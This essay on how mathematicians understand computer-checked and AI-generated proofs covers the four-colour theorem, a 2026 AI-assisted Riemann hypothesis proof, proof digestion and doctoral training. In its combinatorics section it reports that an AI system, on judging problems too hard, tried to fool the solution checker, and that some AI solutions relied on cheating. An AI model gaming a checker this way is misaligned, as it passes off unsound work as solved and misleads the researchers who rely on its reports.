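The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. To prove it, suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If this map has a country with only three, shrinking that country away leaves a smaller map, which needs only four colours. Its colouring leaves one of the four free for the missing country, so the original map didn't need five, which is a contradiction. Four neighbours take a little more work, but the case of five remained unsolved for about a century.

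In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced that case with well over a thousand larger patterns of countries. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these patterns, and used 1,200 hours of computing to show that it could not contain any of them.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey (read through and check) the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem, so belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine. Boston Review quotes him as saying that accepting the proof meant "changing the sense of the underlying concept of 'proof'". The British mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that personal understanding was the essential element of a proof, and that nobody could have it while part of the argument was hidden in a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier formalized the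 entire proof in a proof assistant, which removed most of the reason to doubt the computation but did not address Bonsall's objection.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture led to a similar dispute. Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of space. *Varieties of Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2023) explains that Thomas Hales proved in 1998 that any denser arrangement would have to contain a finite cluster of spheres of a particular kind. A program listed every possible structure for such a cluster, replaced the geometric conditions with simpler linear inequalities, and showed that no cluster could satisfy them all. The argument took about 250 pages, plus the code. The referees spent years on it and gave up, exhausted, but the *Annals of Mathematics* published it anyway. Hales then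 organised a formal proof, which a team finished in 2014.

One of Avigad's colleagues wrote that, to a traditional mathematician, Hales's proof was "nothing like solving the conjecture", because part of it provides no concepts. Mathematicians responded much more warmly to Maryna Viazovska's proof for spheres in eight dimensions, which is short, connects sphere packing with modular forms, and explains the special role of the E8 lattice. The two theorems are equally certain, so the difference in reception is good evidence that mathematicians were missing something other than certainty in Hales's proof.

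People wrote nearly all of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but it runs to thousands of pages by many authors, and nobody expects any one mathematician to know the whole. After declaring the proof complete, Gorenstein began writing a shorter version with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, partly because the people who knew the original arguments were ageing.

| Proof | Can a reader see why the result holds? | Does anyone have the relevant abilities? | Does a community hold it? |
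|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours | Not from the computer check | People can reconstruct the plan but cannot check every pattern by hand | Yes, and others have shortened and formalized it |
| Kepler conjecture | Not from the calculations | People can reconstruct the plan but cannot do the calculations by hand | Yes, mainly specialists in discrete geometry and formal proof |
| Finite simple groups | In many of the parts | Experts have them for the parts they know | Yes, as long as enough experts remain |

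Thurston's account is the most generous in every row, which could be a reason to distrust it. If accepting and using a proof were enough to understand it, a community could come to understand a machine's proof just by citing it often enough. But Thurston also wants people to think more clearly because of a result, and somebody did learn from each part of the classification and teach it to others.

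### Understanding in a model or a library

Language models have made some of these questions more urgent because they can do more than check cases. Perhaps a model, or a formal library such as Mathlib, could hold the understanding of a proof for people. Daniel Litt finds that idea unsatisfying, and the three accounts give different reasons to agree or disagree with him.

On Avigad's account, a model could understand a proof, because he deliberately leaves open whether the abilities that make up understanding belong to a student, a neural network or a whole community. Some of the evidence that AI systems have such abilities is already strong. He counts the ability to discover a proof, and others like it, as part of understanding it, and the best AI systems showed that ability in First Proof's October round. But the June referees had complained that the systems passed over the hard steps, and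 knowing which step is hard is also on his list. On this account, a model could therefore understand some aspects of a proof and miss others, as a student might, and researchers can measure which.

On this account, Mathlib doesn't understand proofs any more than a textbook does, because it has no abilities. Steiner's account is more favorable to libraries because it treats explanation as a feature of proofs. If a formal library contained the Gaussian-integer proof, the proof would be as explanatory there as anywhere else, though someone would still have to read it to understand anything.

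*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) gives a further reason why a library cannot be enough. A program can only compare formal objects, so to check whether a formal statement expresses the question mathematicians were asking, it needs a formal version of that question. Somebody then has to check that this version is faithful too. The chain ends only when somebody judges, without a formal check, that the symbols mean what people had in mind. The paper takes this to be a human judgement. Its argument shows only that the judgement cannot be a formal derivation, which rules out the library but leaves open whether a language model could judge this.

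On Thurston's account, Litt's dissatisfaction is justified. Thurston defines mathematicians as humans who advance human understanding, so a theorem that only a machine understands does not count as progress until people have learned something from it. Collas openly takes the same position, using "understanding" to mean human understanding throughout his essay. He says that whether a machine could have its own is a real question he will not address.

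Collas also argues that machines cannot mass-produce understanding because each reader has to rebuild it. This is true of people, but a company can copy a trained model onto as many computers as it likes, and if understanding consists of abilities, the copies have it too. The scarcity Collas describes therefore applies to human understanding, and his conclusion matters to the extent that one cares who understands. Mathematicians have good reasons to care, since they want to understand things for themselves, but those reasons are not evidence that machines lack understanding.

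### Nguyen's argument that the standard has always moved

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind accepts that the real value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in Proofs and Prompts, he replies to the medallists that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has changed repeatedly. Geometric construction gave way to symbolic calculation, and later came numerical algorithms, computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and he expects them to build on machine-checked AI proofs in the same way.

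Mathematicians have changed their minds before about which methods give understanding. According to Avigad's 2023 essay, Descartes used algebra to solve geometric problems but did not consider a problem solved until he had turned the answer back into a geometric construction. Newton developed an algebraic form of calculus around 1665, but he held it back and wrote his *Principia* of 1687 in more geometric language because he did not think algebra alone gave a proper understanding. Today almost everyone would say that algebra does give a proper understanding of many of the same problems. Avigad thinks computational methods could come to be accepted in a similar way if they help to answer questions that mathematicians already care about.

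But the history is weaker evidence than Nguyen's argument requires. Algebra prevailed because people who learned it could do things they could not do before. A mathematician who applies a theorem without being able to follow its proof gains the ability to use it but does not learn to prove anything similar. On Avigad's account, this is a real but partial gain. On Steiner's account, changing the standard cannot help, because a proof that only confirms a result does not become an explanation when people lower their expectations.

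On Thurston's account, the value of a machine proof depends on whether people come to understand it. Division of labour worked for the finite simple groups because someone knew each part well, but a machine proof may at first have nobody who understands it. Nguyen acknowledges that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and thinks this could be useful because people would have to decide what is worth understanding. If mathematicians do this work, the result becomes part of what the community understands. Nguyen's argument therefore depends on people explaining AI proofs.

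Nguyen's second argument, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury", because the natural world is full of things we don't fully understand. He thinks people who believe that mathematical truths exist independently of us should welcome machines that find more of them. This is a good reason to want machine proofs, especially for an engineer who needs to know whether a method works, but it doesn't give mathematicians a reason to stop wanting to understand proofs.

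### What a paper certifies

Weinreich opposes all use of AI in mathematics and wants departments to favour AI-free papers. His essay begins with an experiment from July 2026. Ronnie Cheng had finished but not yet released a paper on matroids, which are abstract versions of the idea of independence, and he gave the project to an AI system called Danus. Cheng and two colleagues reported that Danus, without access to the paper, found an equivalent proof and wrote its own paper.

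This matters to Weinreich because he thinks a paper certifies that its author has completely understood a piece of mathematics, which he says is why universities judge mathematicians by their papers. He adds that writing is an essential step in reaching that understanding, and that papers produced without it have little mathematical value even if they prove important results.

Avigad's account supports the idea of a certificate. Writing a correct paper unaided takes many of the abilities on his list, so a finished paper used to be good evidence that its author had them, but an AI-written paper is not. If abilities are what matter, departments can also test them in other ways, and Weinreich in effect suggests one. Anyone who could show that they understood a paper as well as its author would be entitled to become its co-owner, even after publication. He admits this would take an immense amount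 of time, because explaining a whole paper to sceptical listeners often takes an entire graduate course.

His claim about writing is only partly right, because writing probably tests and deepens understanding more than it creates it. Many mathematicians would agree that they understand best what they have written up themselves. But Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields Medallist, said in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) that an author knows what is right long before filling in all the details, and that gaining this intuition is the most enjoyable part. Thurston described having a clear and complete flow of ideas for his theorem on three-dimensional spaces, then finding it hard to explain them in a way others could follow.

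The claim that a paper has little value unless its author understands it is less convincing. An OpenAI model, not a human, came up with the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. On the same podcast, Alex Kontorovich said that about a week later people used its techniques to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem. That problem asks whether any large set of n numbers must produce close to n² different sums or close to n² different products, and the answer turned out to be no. The paper was valuable because its readers could learn something from it. Conversely, Thurston understood his work on foliations thoroughly, but this did not keep the field alive.

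For Thurston, a paper's value depends mainly on what its readers come to understand, and the author's understanding matters because it usually helps them. Weinreich cites Thurston to support the idea that doing mathematics is an end in itself. Thurston does defend the joy of doing mathematics, but he measures success by whether the work helps people think more clearly.

### From building to interpreting

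Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, suggests that understanding may change. Mathematicians have often thought of understanding as constructive, because it deepens as a person rebuilds a proof in their own mind. When an opaque system produces the result, Moradifam says, the mathematician may build less and interpret more, trying to extract meaning from a finished argument.

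Most mathematicians have always learned most of their theorems by interpreting other people's proofs. On Hamami and Morris's account, reading a proof well means reproducing the reasoning that led to each step. Readers of an AI proof may get less help with this. McKay could tell his readers that the idea came from the case p = 2, and a confused reader could write to him. If a system found its proof by trying thousands of routes, the one that worked may not have followed any plan that a person would recognise.

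Hamami and Morris say that a proof has an architecture because a rational planner produced it. Taken strictly, this means that a proof found by blind search has nothing for a reader to reconstruct, which seems too strict. Somebody who read McKay's proof without its introduction could still notice the connection with multiplication tables, and would then understand the proof whether or not McKay had thought of it that way. The plan a reader reconstructs only has to make sense of the proof, even if the proof was found some other way.

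But devising such a plan takes more work than following an author's. Mathematicians already do something similar when they revise their own proofs. Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof that ideals, which replace ordinary whole numbers in more general number systems, factorise uniquely into primes. Avigad compares this kind of revision to the way programmers reorganise working code. In such cases, the interpreter builds new definitions and lemmas, and the two roles largely merge.

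If a company releases a summary of its model's reasoning, readers can learn part of the plan behind a proof. OpenAI released summaries for only a few of its October results, so readers of the others have to work out for themselves why anyone would have tried the steps that succeeded.

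## How a machine proof becomes human knowledge

Terence Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for the work that turns a correct proof into shared understanding. Somebody first checks that the formal statement matches what mathematicians intended and that the proof is valid. People then shorten the proof, isolate its new idea, write it up and lecture on it. Later they generalise the result and teach it to students.

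Turning a proof into human knowledge has usually taken decades. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below any large number. Donald Newman found a much shorter argument in 1980, and Don Zagier presented it in four pages in 1997. Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and shortening it for the first time took five days in November 2026, but the later steps have barely begun.

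### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. The standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives 50,849,235, about 1,700 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate's error in counting the primes below any x from 2,657 upwards is less than (√x log x)/(8π), or about 26,000 for a billion. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the error, and a zero off the centre line would add a wave that would eventually exceed this limit.

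The proof developed from an argument about a simpler problem. For the elliptic curve y² + y = x³ − x², subtracting the number of solutions modulo p from p gives −2, −1 and 1 for the primes p = 2, 3 and 5. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that for any elliptic curve this difference is at most 2√p in size, which is about 2.8, 3.5 and 4.5 for these primes. André Weil extended this to all curves in the 1940s. The result is known as the Riemann hypothesis for curves, because a zeta function built from the counts also has all its zeros on one line.

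In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a large class of curves. He built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution of the curve's equation. A polynomial of degree 1,100 has at most 1,100 zeros, and a point counts as ten of them if the polynomial and its first nine derivatives all vanish there. If every solution counts ten times, there are at most 110 solutions. Nobody knew how to do this for the original Riemann hypothesis, because it concerns whole numbers, and a whole number has no derivatives.

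Levent Alpöge had planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis since his student days. He recognised a version of Stepanov's argument without the repeated zeros in OpenAI's release of 6 October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's timeline runs from that release to 16 November, less than six weeks later.

Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for whole numbers. They replaced repeated zeros with theta lifts, operations that convert a highly symmetric function of one kind into one of another kind. Each lift in a chain serves as one more repetition. Alpöge predicted that fellow mathematicians would "fall out of their chairs" at Claude's proposal that a sum over the numbers up to X needed a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million.

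He also wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he had little mastery of one of the main subjects involved. Part of his timeline paraphrases a summary by Claude that he warned might make no sense. When he announced the proof on 20 November, possibly no person understood all of it.

Claude could produce a conventional text, but it was more than 250,000 pages long. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Alpöge thought it wrong to publish such a text and released only the Lean code.

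### Checking 17 million lines

The code had about 17 million lines. Williams thinks that is probably more than all the Lean ever written by people (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Nobody was going to read it, so the volunteers who maintain Lean's tools and library checked it by machine. The next day they published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), which certified both the statement and the proof.

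People could judge the statement for themselves because it is short. The project behind *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had already put it into Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory examined it:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. Riemann already knew that the negative even numbers are zeros. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean has to return something everywhere. Without that exclusion, the truth of the statement could depend on an arbitrary choice by whoever wrote the definition.

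Volunteers then put this statement in a file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the library, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

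Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks with the help of Claude. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind the results, which include the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these relatives of the zeta function to study primes grouped by their remainders after division by a fixed number.

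Referees once spent years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture and gave up. In this case, the only work left for people was to agree on what to check and to read a few lines of Lean. But people had already spent years building Mathlib, the checkers and the formal definition of the zeta function. A conjecture in an area that Mathlib does not cover would take much longer.

### Shorter is not the same as clearer

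Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument enormously, and soon. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, some 220 times shorter than the original. According to Rubinstein, it passed a five-hour check by six kernels.

AI systems are well suited to shortening proofs, because Lean immediately rejects a shortened version that fails and people have little to do beyond deciding that shorter is better.

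A shorter proof is not necessarily easier to read, however. Sernau's group also posted an edition for human readers, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. No program can score a proof's readability the way it can count lines. Even the compact edition would fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines to a page, not counting proofs of the Mathlib results it uses.

### What number theorists have learned so far

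Rubinstein has also been trying to explain the proof. The first version of his guide, which appeared on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, in the style of classical number theory, and restricted it to the Riemann zeta function. The guide deduces the hypothesis from two technical estimates and one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright, and works through only the simplest case in full.

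Number theorists therefore know that the hypothesis is true, which family of arguments the proof belongs to, and which inequality the proof mainly relies on. They do not yet have a written explanation of why that inequality holds.

They also don't know whether the proof contains ideas that will help elsewhere. Williams wrote on 24 November that its length, breadth and rough state made this impossible to judge. In March, Tao explained that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection. A chain of √X theta lifts sounds like a candidate for such a connection, but nobody has yet used it to prove something unrelated. Mathematicians took about a week to do this after the unit distance result.

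Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Tao expects that digesting the proof will take time and suggests that a human collaborator could help, according to UCLA's newsroom summary, *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?*

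A proof written by a person could also be a source of understanding. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft of more than 900 pages without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Ravi Vakil made the draft public within hours of the announcement. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If the proof turns out to be right, readers will be able to ask Masullo why he took each step.

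The Clay Mathematics Institute faces the same question over its million-dollar prize. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before AI and the institute had not decided what to do. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute holds that formal verification is not enough and that mathematicians must also understand the proof.

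AI has already made material for a wider audience. By 28 November Claude Fable 5.2 had built an interactive website, Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), at the request of Casey Dunn, a biologist at Yale. It starts with a sum that a reader can do by hand, works up to the zeros, and devotes one of its eight chapters to the proof. The other chapters draw on 167 years of attempts to explain the hypothesis, far longer than anyone has had to explain the proof.

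### Technical debt

Programmers who patch a program in a hurry take on technical debt, because whoever changes it later has to untangle the patch first. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, applies this idea to theorems in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). A result that people use before they understand it leaves extra work for later researchers.

Cohn's main example of an undigested proof comes from a human mathematician, Shinichi Mochizuki, who published what he says is a proof of the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers that satisfy a + b = c. Other mathematicians have not been able to follow it fully. Cohn has not studied the proof, but says that even supposing it is right, it has had little of the impact one would hope for. He thinks current AI systems produce many more proofs of this sort, because they are much better at solving problems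 than at communicating the solutions. Human work often starts out just as messy, but mathematicians usually try to clean it up.

Some uses of an undigested theorem create little debt. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Their conclusions are now theorems, and mathematicians can use them without opening Alpöge's files.

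Square numbers leave only the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 4 on division by 7, so 3 is the smallest remainder that never appears. In 1990 Eric Bach proved that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, the smallest missing remainder for a prime p is less than 2(log p)². For a prime of about a hundred digits, a computer therefore has to search only up to about 106,000. A programmer who relies on this bound needs to know only the statement, and Lean has checked the hypothesis behind it.

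Mathematicians have to understand a machine proof when they want to reuse its method. Alpöge expects his argument to extend to a still wider family of zeta functions, and anyone who wants to extend it by hand must first find out how it works.

Writing a clear account of a machine proof early saves time only if enough people later need its method. Suppose, for illustration, that the account takes six expert-weeks to write, and that without it each user spends two weeks extracting the parts she needs. With three users, the total time is the same either way. With ten, writing the account saves 14 weeks, and with only one, it wastes four. A community with hundreds of machine proofs should therefore write accounts of only some of them, and it has to guess which ones people will want to build on.

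Waiting to write an explanation of a machine proof could save work. If AI systems are getting better at explaining as quickly as they got better at proving, an account that takes six weeks now may take two days next year. But in the meantime, the people who could understand the proof may retire or change fields, as happened with the finite simple groups. AI systems can also easily build new results on proofs that people have not yet understood, so the next reader may have several layers to work through.

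### Ten solutions in combinatorics

The Italian mathematicians Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem after expecting their questions to be too hard for AI. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* collects 29 open problems in which algebra produces a family of polynomials whose coefficients are non-negative whole numbers. In each, the task is to find something that the coefficients count, or to explain a symmetry among them.

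One solved example uses the five staircase paths that go up (N) and right (E) from one corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the opposite one without dropping below the diagonal. The algebra gives the polynomial 1 + 2q + q² + q³, in which the coefficient of qᵏ is the number of paths with k whole squares between the path and the diagonal.

| Path | Squares between path and diagonal |
|---|---|
| NENENE | 0 |
| NNEENE | 1 |
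| NENNEE | 1 |
| NNENEE | 2 |
| NNNEEE | 3 |

One path has no squares, two have one, one has two, and one has three, which matches the polynomial. Someone could cheat by listing the five paths in any order and labelling them 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. These labels would fit the polynomial without explaining it. Checking more cases would not expose the trick, and even a Lean proof that the labels fit at every size would not make the rule natural, so a person has to judge the rule itself.

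Cainelli and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra two hours on each problem, and it solved none. OpenAI then tried its internal models and sent back proposed solutions to 21 problems. The group considers ten genuine and found that at least four relied on some form of cheating. It has not yet been able to assess one of the most interesting, a proposed explanation of a symmetry that mathematicians have been trying to understand for decades.

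AI can help sort such a pile. The group asked GPT-6 Astra to judge 102 made-up submissions, half honest and half designed to hide a trick, and it got every one right in less than 14 seconds each. The test problems were simpler than the real ones. Although the model could evidently recognise cheating, when it attempted the real problems itself it often judged one too hard and began trying to fool the checker.

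The group found the genuine solutions poorly written and hard to understand. It plans to share the AI documents with researchers who want to digest them, and to keep them off arXiv. Groups would announce which result they were working on, establish which ideas are new, and publish a readable paper that acknowledges the AI. The people who did this work would give the conference talks. The group also wants everyone to digest a result before building on it, which would keep undigested results from piling up but slow down anyone who only needs the statement.

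Cainelli and colleagues separate three contributions: choosing problems and running the AI on them, training the AI, and digesting what it produces. They want mathematicians to value the first and third more highly. They do both themselves, so their view calls for some caution, but they also know how much work is involved.

### Thirty-nine working years

The work of turning machine proofs into human knowledge is easy to underestimate. Suppose that AI systems release 300 results and that each takes two experts three weeks. That is 1,800 expert-weeks, or about 39 years of work for one person at 46 working weeks a year. The three weeks is an assumption, and some of the results would take an afternoon while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will take far longer.

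| Assumption | Expert-weeks | Working years for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 results, two experts, three weeks each | 1,800 | 39 |
| The same, with AI cutting three weeks to one | 600 | 13 |
| 300 results every month for a year, three weeks each | 21,600 | 470 |

Mathematics has enough people to do 39 person-years of work in a few months, but only a few dozen of them may be able to digest a given proof in algebraic combinatorics, and they have their own research, students and refereeing. If a result like this arrived every month, digesting them all would take more than 150 people working full time, even if AI made the work three times faster.

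Famous results also draw attention away from each other. On the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. Williams says it would have been huge news on any other day.

### Shared libraries

Formal libraries can save some of this labour, because once one person has worked out a definition, everyone can use it. Alpöge's code for the Riemann proof, for example, depends directly only on Mathlib, so volunteers who had never met him could compare it with a statement they already trusted.

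They could do the same with his lemmas. The proof needs many published theorems that nobody had put into Lean before, and Rubinstein has begun to list them. General Lean versions of these theorems would be useful to people with no interest in the zeta function. But Claude wrote its versions to prove one theorem, and rewriting them for general use is the kind of work that the E8 project's leaders feared nobody would do once the headline result was out.

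Tau Ceti, a project to extend Mathlib, gives more of that work to machines. According to Lean's website, people draw up a roadmap of what the library should contain, AI systems write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs. This lets people decide at least partly which definitions to use, and it saves volunteers' time on details. The risk is that the library will grow faster than anyone learns what is in it, and so build up its own technical debt.

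The tools also need funding. Lean's developers work for a nonprofit organisation, and the AI company Harmonic announced a donation to it in 2026, according to Lean's list of milestones. Companies benefit greatly from a free checker that everyone trusts, so they have a reason to keep supporting it. They have less reason to support the slower work of making a library pleasant to learn from.

### Digestion as a kind of theory building

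Some parts of digesting a machine proof, such as repairing citations or compiling 175,187 files, create no new concepts and so are not theory building. Isolating the idea in a proof can count as theory building, because it often means finding the definition that shortens a long argument.

The history of the Riemann hypothesis includes an unusually good example of why mathematicians keep working on a theorem after it is proved. Stepanov found his elementary argument for Weil's theorem two decades after the theorem had been settled, so nobody needed a second proof to know it was true. Enrico Bombieri then used a lecture at the Bourbaki seminar in Paris, where mathematicians explain recent work by other people, to simplify the argument and extend it to all curves. Half a century later, Alpöge and Claude built on Stepanov's method, which might not have existed if mathematicians had stopped working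 on the theorem once they knew it was true.

This suggests that a digested proof counts as theory if it proves something the original could not, or if someone who could not have used the original can use it to prove something. Neither Rubinstein's guide nor the 76,000-line proof does this yet.

Boaz Barak expects that AI will also explain its own findings, using abstraction to make them understandable. The November results give him some support. Claude helped to shrink the proof enormously within days, and helped Rubinstein write hundreds of pages of explanation. But the system that shrank the proof could measure its progress by counting lines, and explanation has no comparable measure. The best substitute may be to test readers. Developers could give two groups of students different accounts of a proof, set both groups new problems, and reward the account that helped more. This would be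 slow, but AI companies run large tutoring businesses and could collect such evidence.

Cohn and Collas both think that each reader has to rebuild the ideas for herself, so even perfect explanations would leave some of the work to people.

Hardly anyone currently has the job of digesting proofs. Anthropic's staff produced the short Lean proof as part of their work, and Alpöge, who plans to write up the argument and lecture on it, also works there. Rubinstein and Thorne have university posts. Most academics still earn little credit for polishing someone else's discovery, although Cohn expects this to change, perhaps quickly.

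The cost is not large by the standards of AI companies. At $80,000 a year per mathematician, 39 years of digestion would cost about $3.1 million. OpenAI's October sweep produced more than 300 results and probably cost at most $4 million, so digesting AI results may well cost at least as much as finding them. The Princeton advisory group has asked companies to help pay for this work. Money alone would not produce two experts for each result, and the experts it did pay for would need to believe that spending a year explaining a machine's proof would not hurt their next job application.

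## How mathematicians are trained when AI can solve the practice problems

The experts who can explain a machine proof learned their subject by proving things themselves, mostly while studying for a PhD. A supervisor usually starts a new student on an unsolved problem that looks approachable. Gowers (2026) reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that a chatbot solved problems of this kind in the spring of 2026, with less than an hour of thinking time on each.

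### The gentle open problem

Good starter problems are hard to find, because the supervisor has to guess which questions are open only because they have had little attention. In combinatorics, Gowers recommends looking in papers that introduce a new quantity. Such a quantity raises so many questions that its inventors can't spend even a week or two on each, so some of them are probably not very hard.

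A student who spends six months on one of these practice problems learns the techniques of the area because she needs them, and she learns from the techniques that fail. If she solves it, she has settled a question that was officially open, which is very encouraging. She also has a first paper, which people who have never met her can take as a sign of promise.

A strong thesis used to be a fairly reliable sign of technical skill, persistence and some degree of judgment, as Koberda (2026) explains in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*.

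### Gowers's experiment

Gowers took his questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson about the sums that members of a set can form. Adding two of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, or one of them to itself, gives seven different sums. The numbers 0, 1, 4 and 6 give ten. Any four different whole numbers give between seven and ten sums, and any k give between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown how to get every count in that range using numbers smaller than 2^k, and he asked whether smaller numbers would be enough.

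ChatGPT 5.5 Pro thought for 17 minutes and found a construction in which the numbers grow only like k², the best possible rate. Its argument and Nathanson's both need sets whose pair sums are all different. Nathanson's implicitly uses powers of two, and the first ten of those run up to 512. ChatGPT used a more compact kind of set that specialists already knew. Ten numbers with the same property can fit between 0 and 55.

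The next question, about sums of h numbers instead of two, was much harder. Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, had worked out exactly which totals are possible for all sufficiently large sets during a summer research programme for undergraduates, but the numbers in his constructions grew exponentially. Gowers asked ChatGPT to reduce that growth.

Rajagopal had built his sets partly from series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. Four copies of one term add up to the next, so some sums coincide, and he used these coincidences to control the total. ChatGPT replaced the series with pairs, each made of a small number and four times that number. It chose small numbers with no coincidences among their short sums. Six numbers built this way contain three pairs in which one number is four times the other, while the series contains five. Three were enough, and the largest number now stays below a power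 of k whose exponent depends only on h. The model spent about 40 minutes on the mathematics and 80 minutes writing it up.

Rajagopal checked the proof and thought it almost certainly correct. He thought ChatGPT's first, smaller improvement was routine, but he called the idea of the pairs original and clever, and said he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two. Gowers judged the result "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". A student would have needed a lot of time just to digest Rajagopal's paper and look for places to improve it.

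Gowers says his own mathematical input was zero, but ChatGPT relied heavily on Rajagopal's framework. Rajagopal also says he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether smaller sets could imitate his series. That question was a large part of the work. The comparison with a thesis chapter is still fair, because most doctoral students also get a framework and a good question from somebody else.

### The new minimum for a contribution

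Gowers concluded that the standard for newcomers has risen. It used to be enough to prove something new that somebody found interesting, but now the minimum is "to prove something that LLMs can't prove". He thought a journal would have accepted ChatGPT's result from a person, but he didn't try to publish it because anyone can read it online and nobody needs the credit.

| What a starter problem gave the student | What remains if a model can solve it in an hour |
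|---|---|
| Technique, learned by needing it | All of it, if she works without the model |
| The encouragement of settling an open question | Little, once she knows a chatbot could have done it |
| A first paper | Little, because anyone can get the result on request |
| Evidence of promise for people who have not met her | None from the paper alone |
| Regular discussion with a supervisor | All of it, if the supervisor still makes time |

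Gowers qualified his conclusion by noting that beginners can use language models too, so a student only has to prove, with a model's help, something the model cannot prove alone. He also doubted whether the conclusion applies outside combinatorics. Research in combinatorics usually starts from a question and reasons back from it, but in other areas people start from a circle of ideas and see where it leads. That requires a sense of which observations are interesting, and he didn't know how good language models would be at that.

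Another objection is that solved problems can still be good training. Aougab (2026) points out in *Navigating the AI crisis* that computers have long been able to solve integrals, and nobody seriously took this as a reason to stop teaching students to do them. By this argument, the practice in the first row of the table is still worthwhile, but that doesn't help a student who needs a paper.

The minimum difficulty also keeps rising. If, for illustration, AI systems each year became able to solve a fifth of the problems that were still safe to give a student, a problem chosen now would have a 41 per cent chance of remaining safe after four years. Gowers noted that someone starting a PhD in the following academic year would finish in 2029 at the earliest, and he guessed that research would by then have changed beyond recognition. According to Koberda, Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate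 students because he worried that a conventional project might prepare them for a career that no longer exists in recognisable form.

### What young mathematicians say

Three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed the people most affected and published the results on 29 October as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), they had planned a questionnaire for their own department, so that they could write to the department about the problems AI was causing. The questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdocs answered anonymously, almost all of them before OpenAI's release of 6 October.

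The main survey question asked whether respondents had become more or less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The figures below come from *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026).

| Subject of the question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% say it fell | 9% say it rose |
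| Getting a job with a path to tenure | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% have less | 10% have more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

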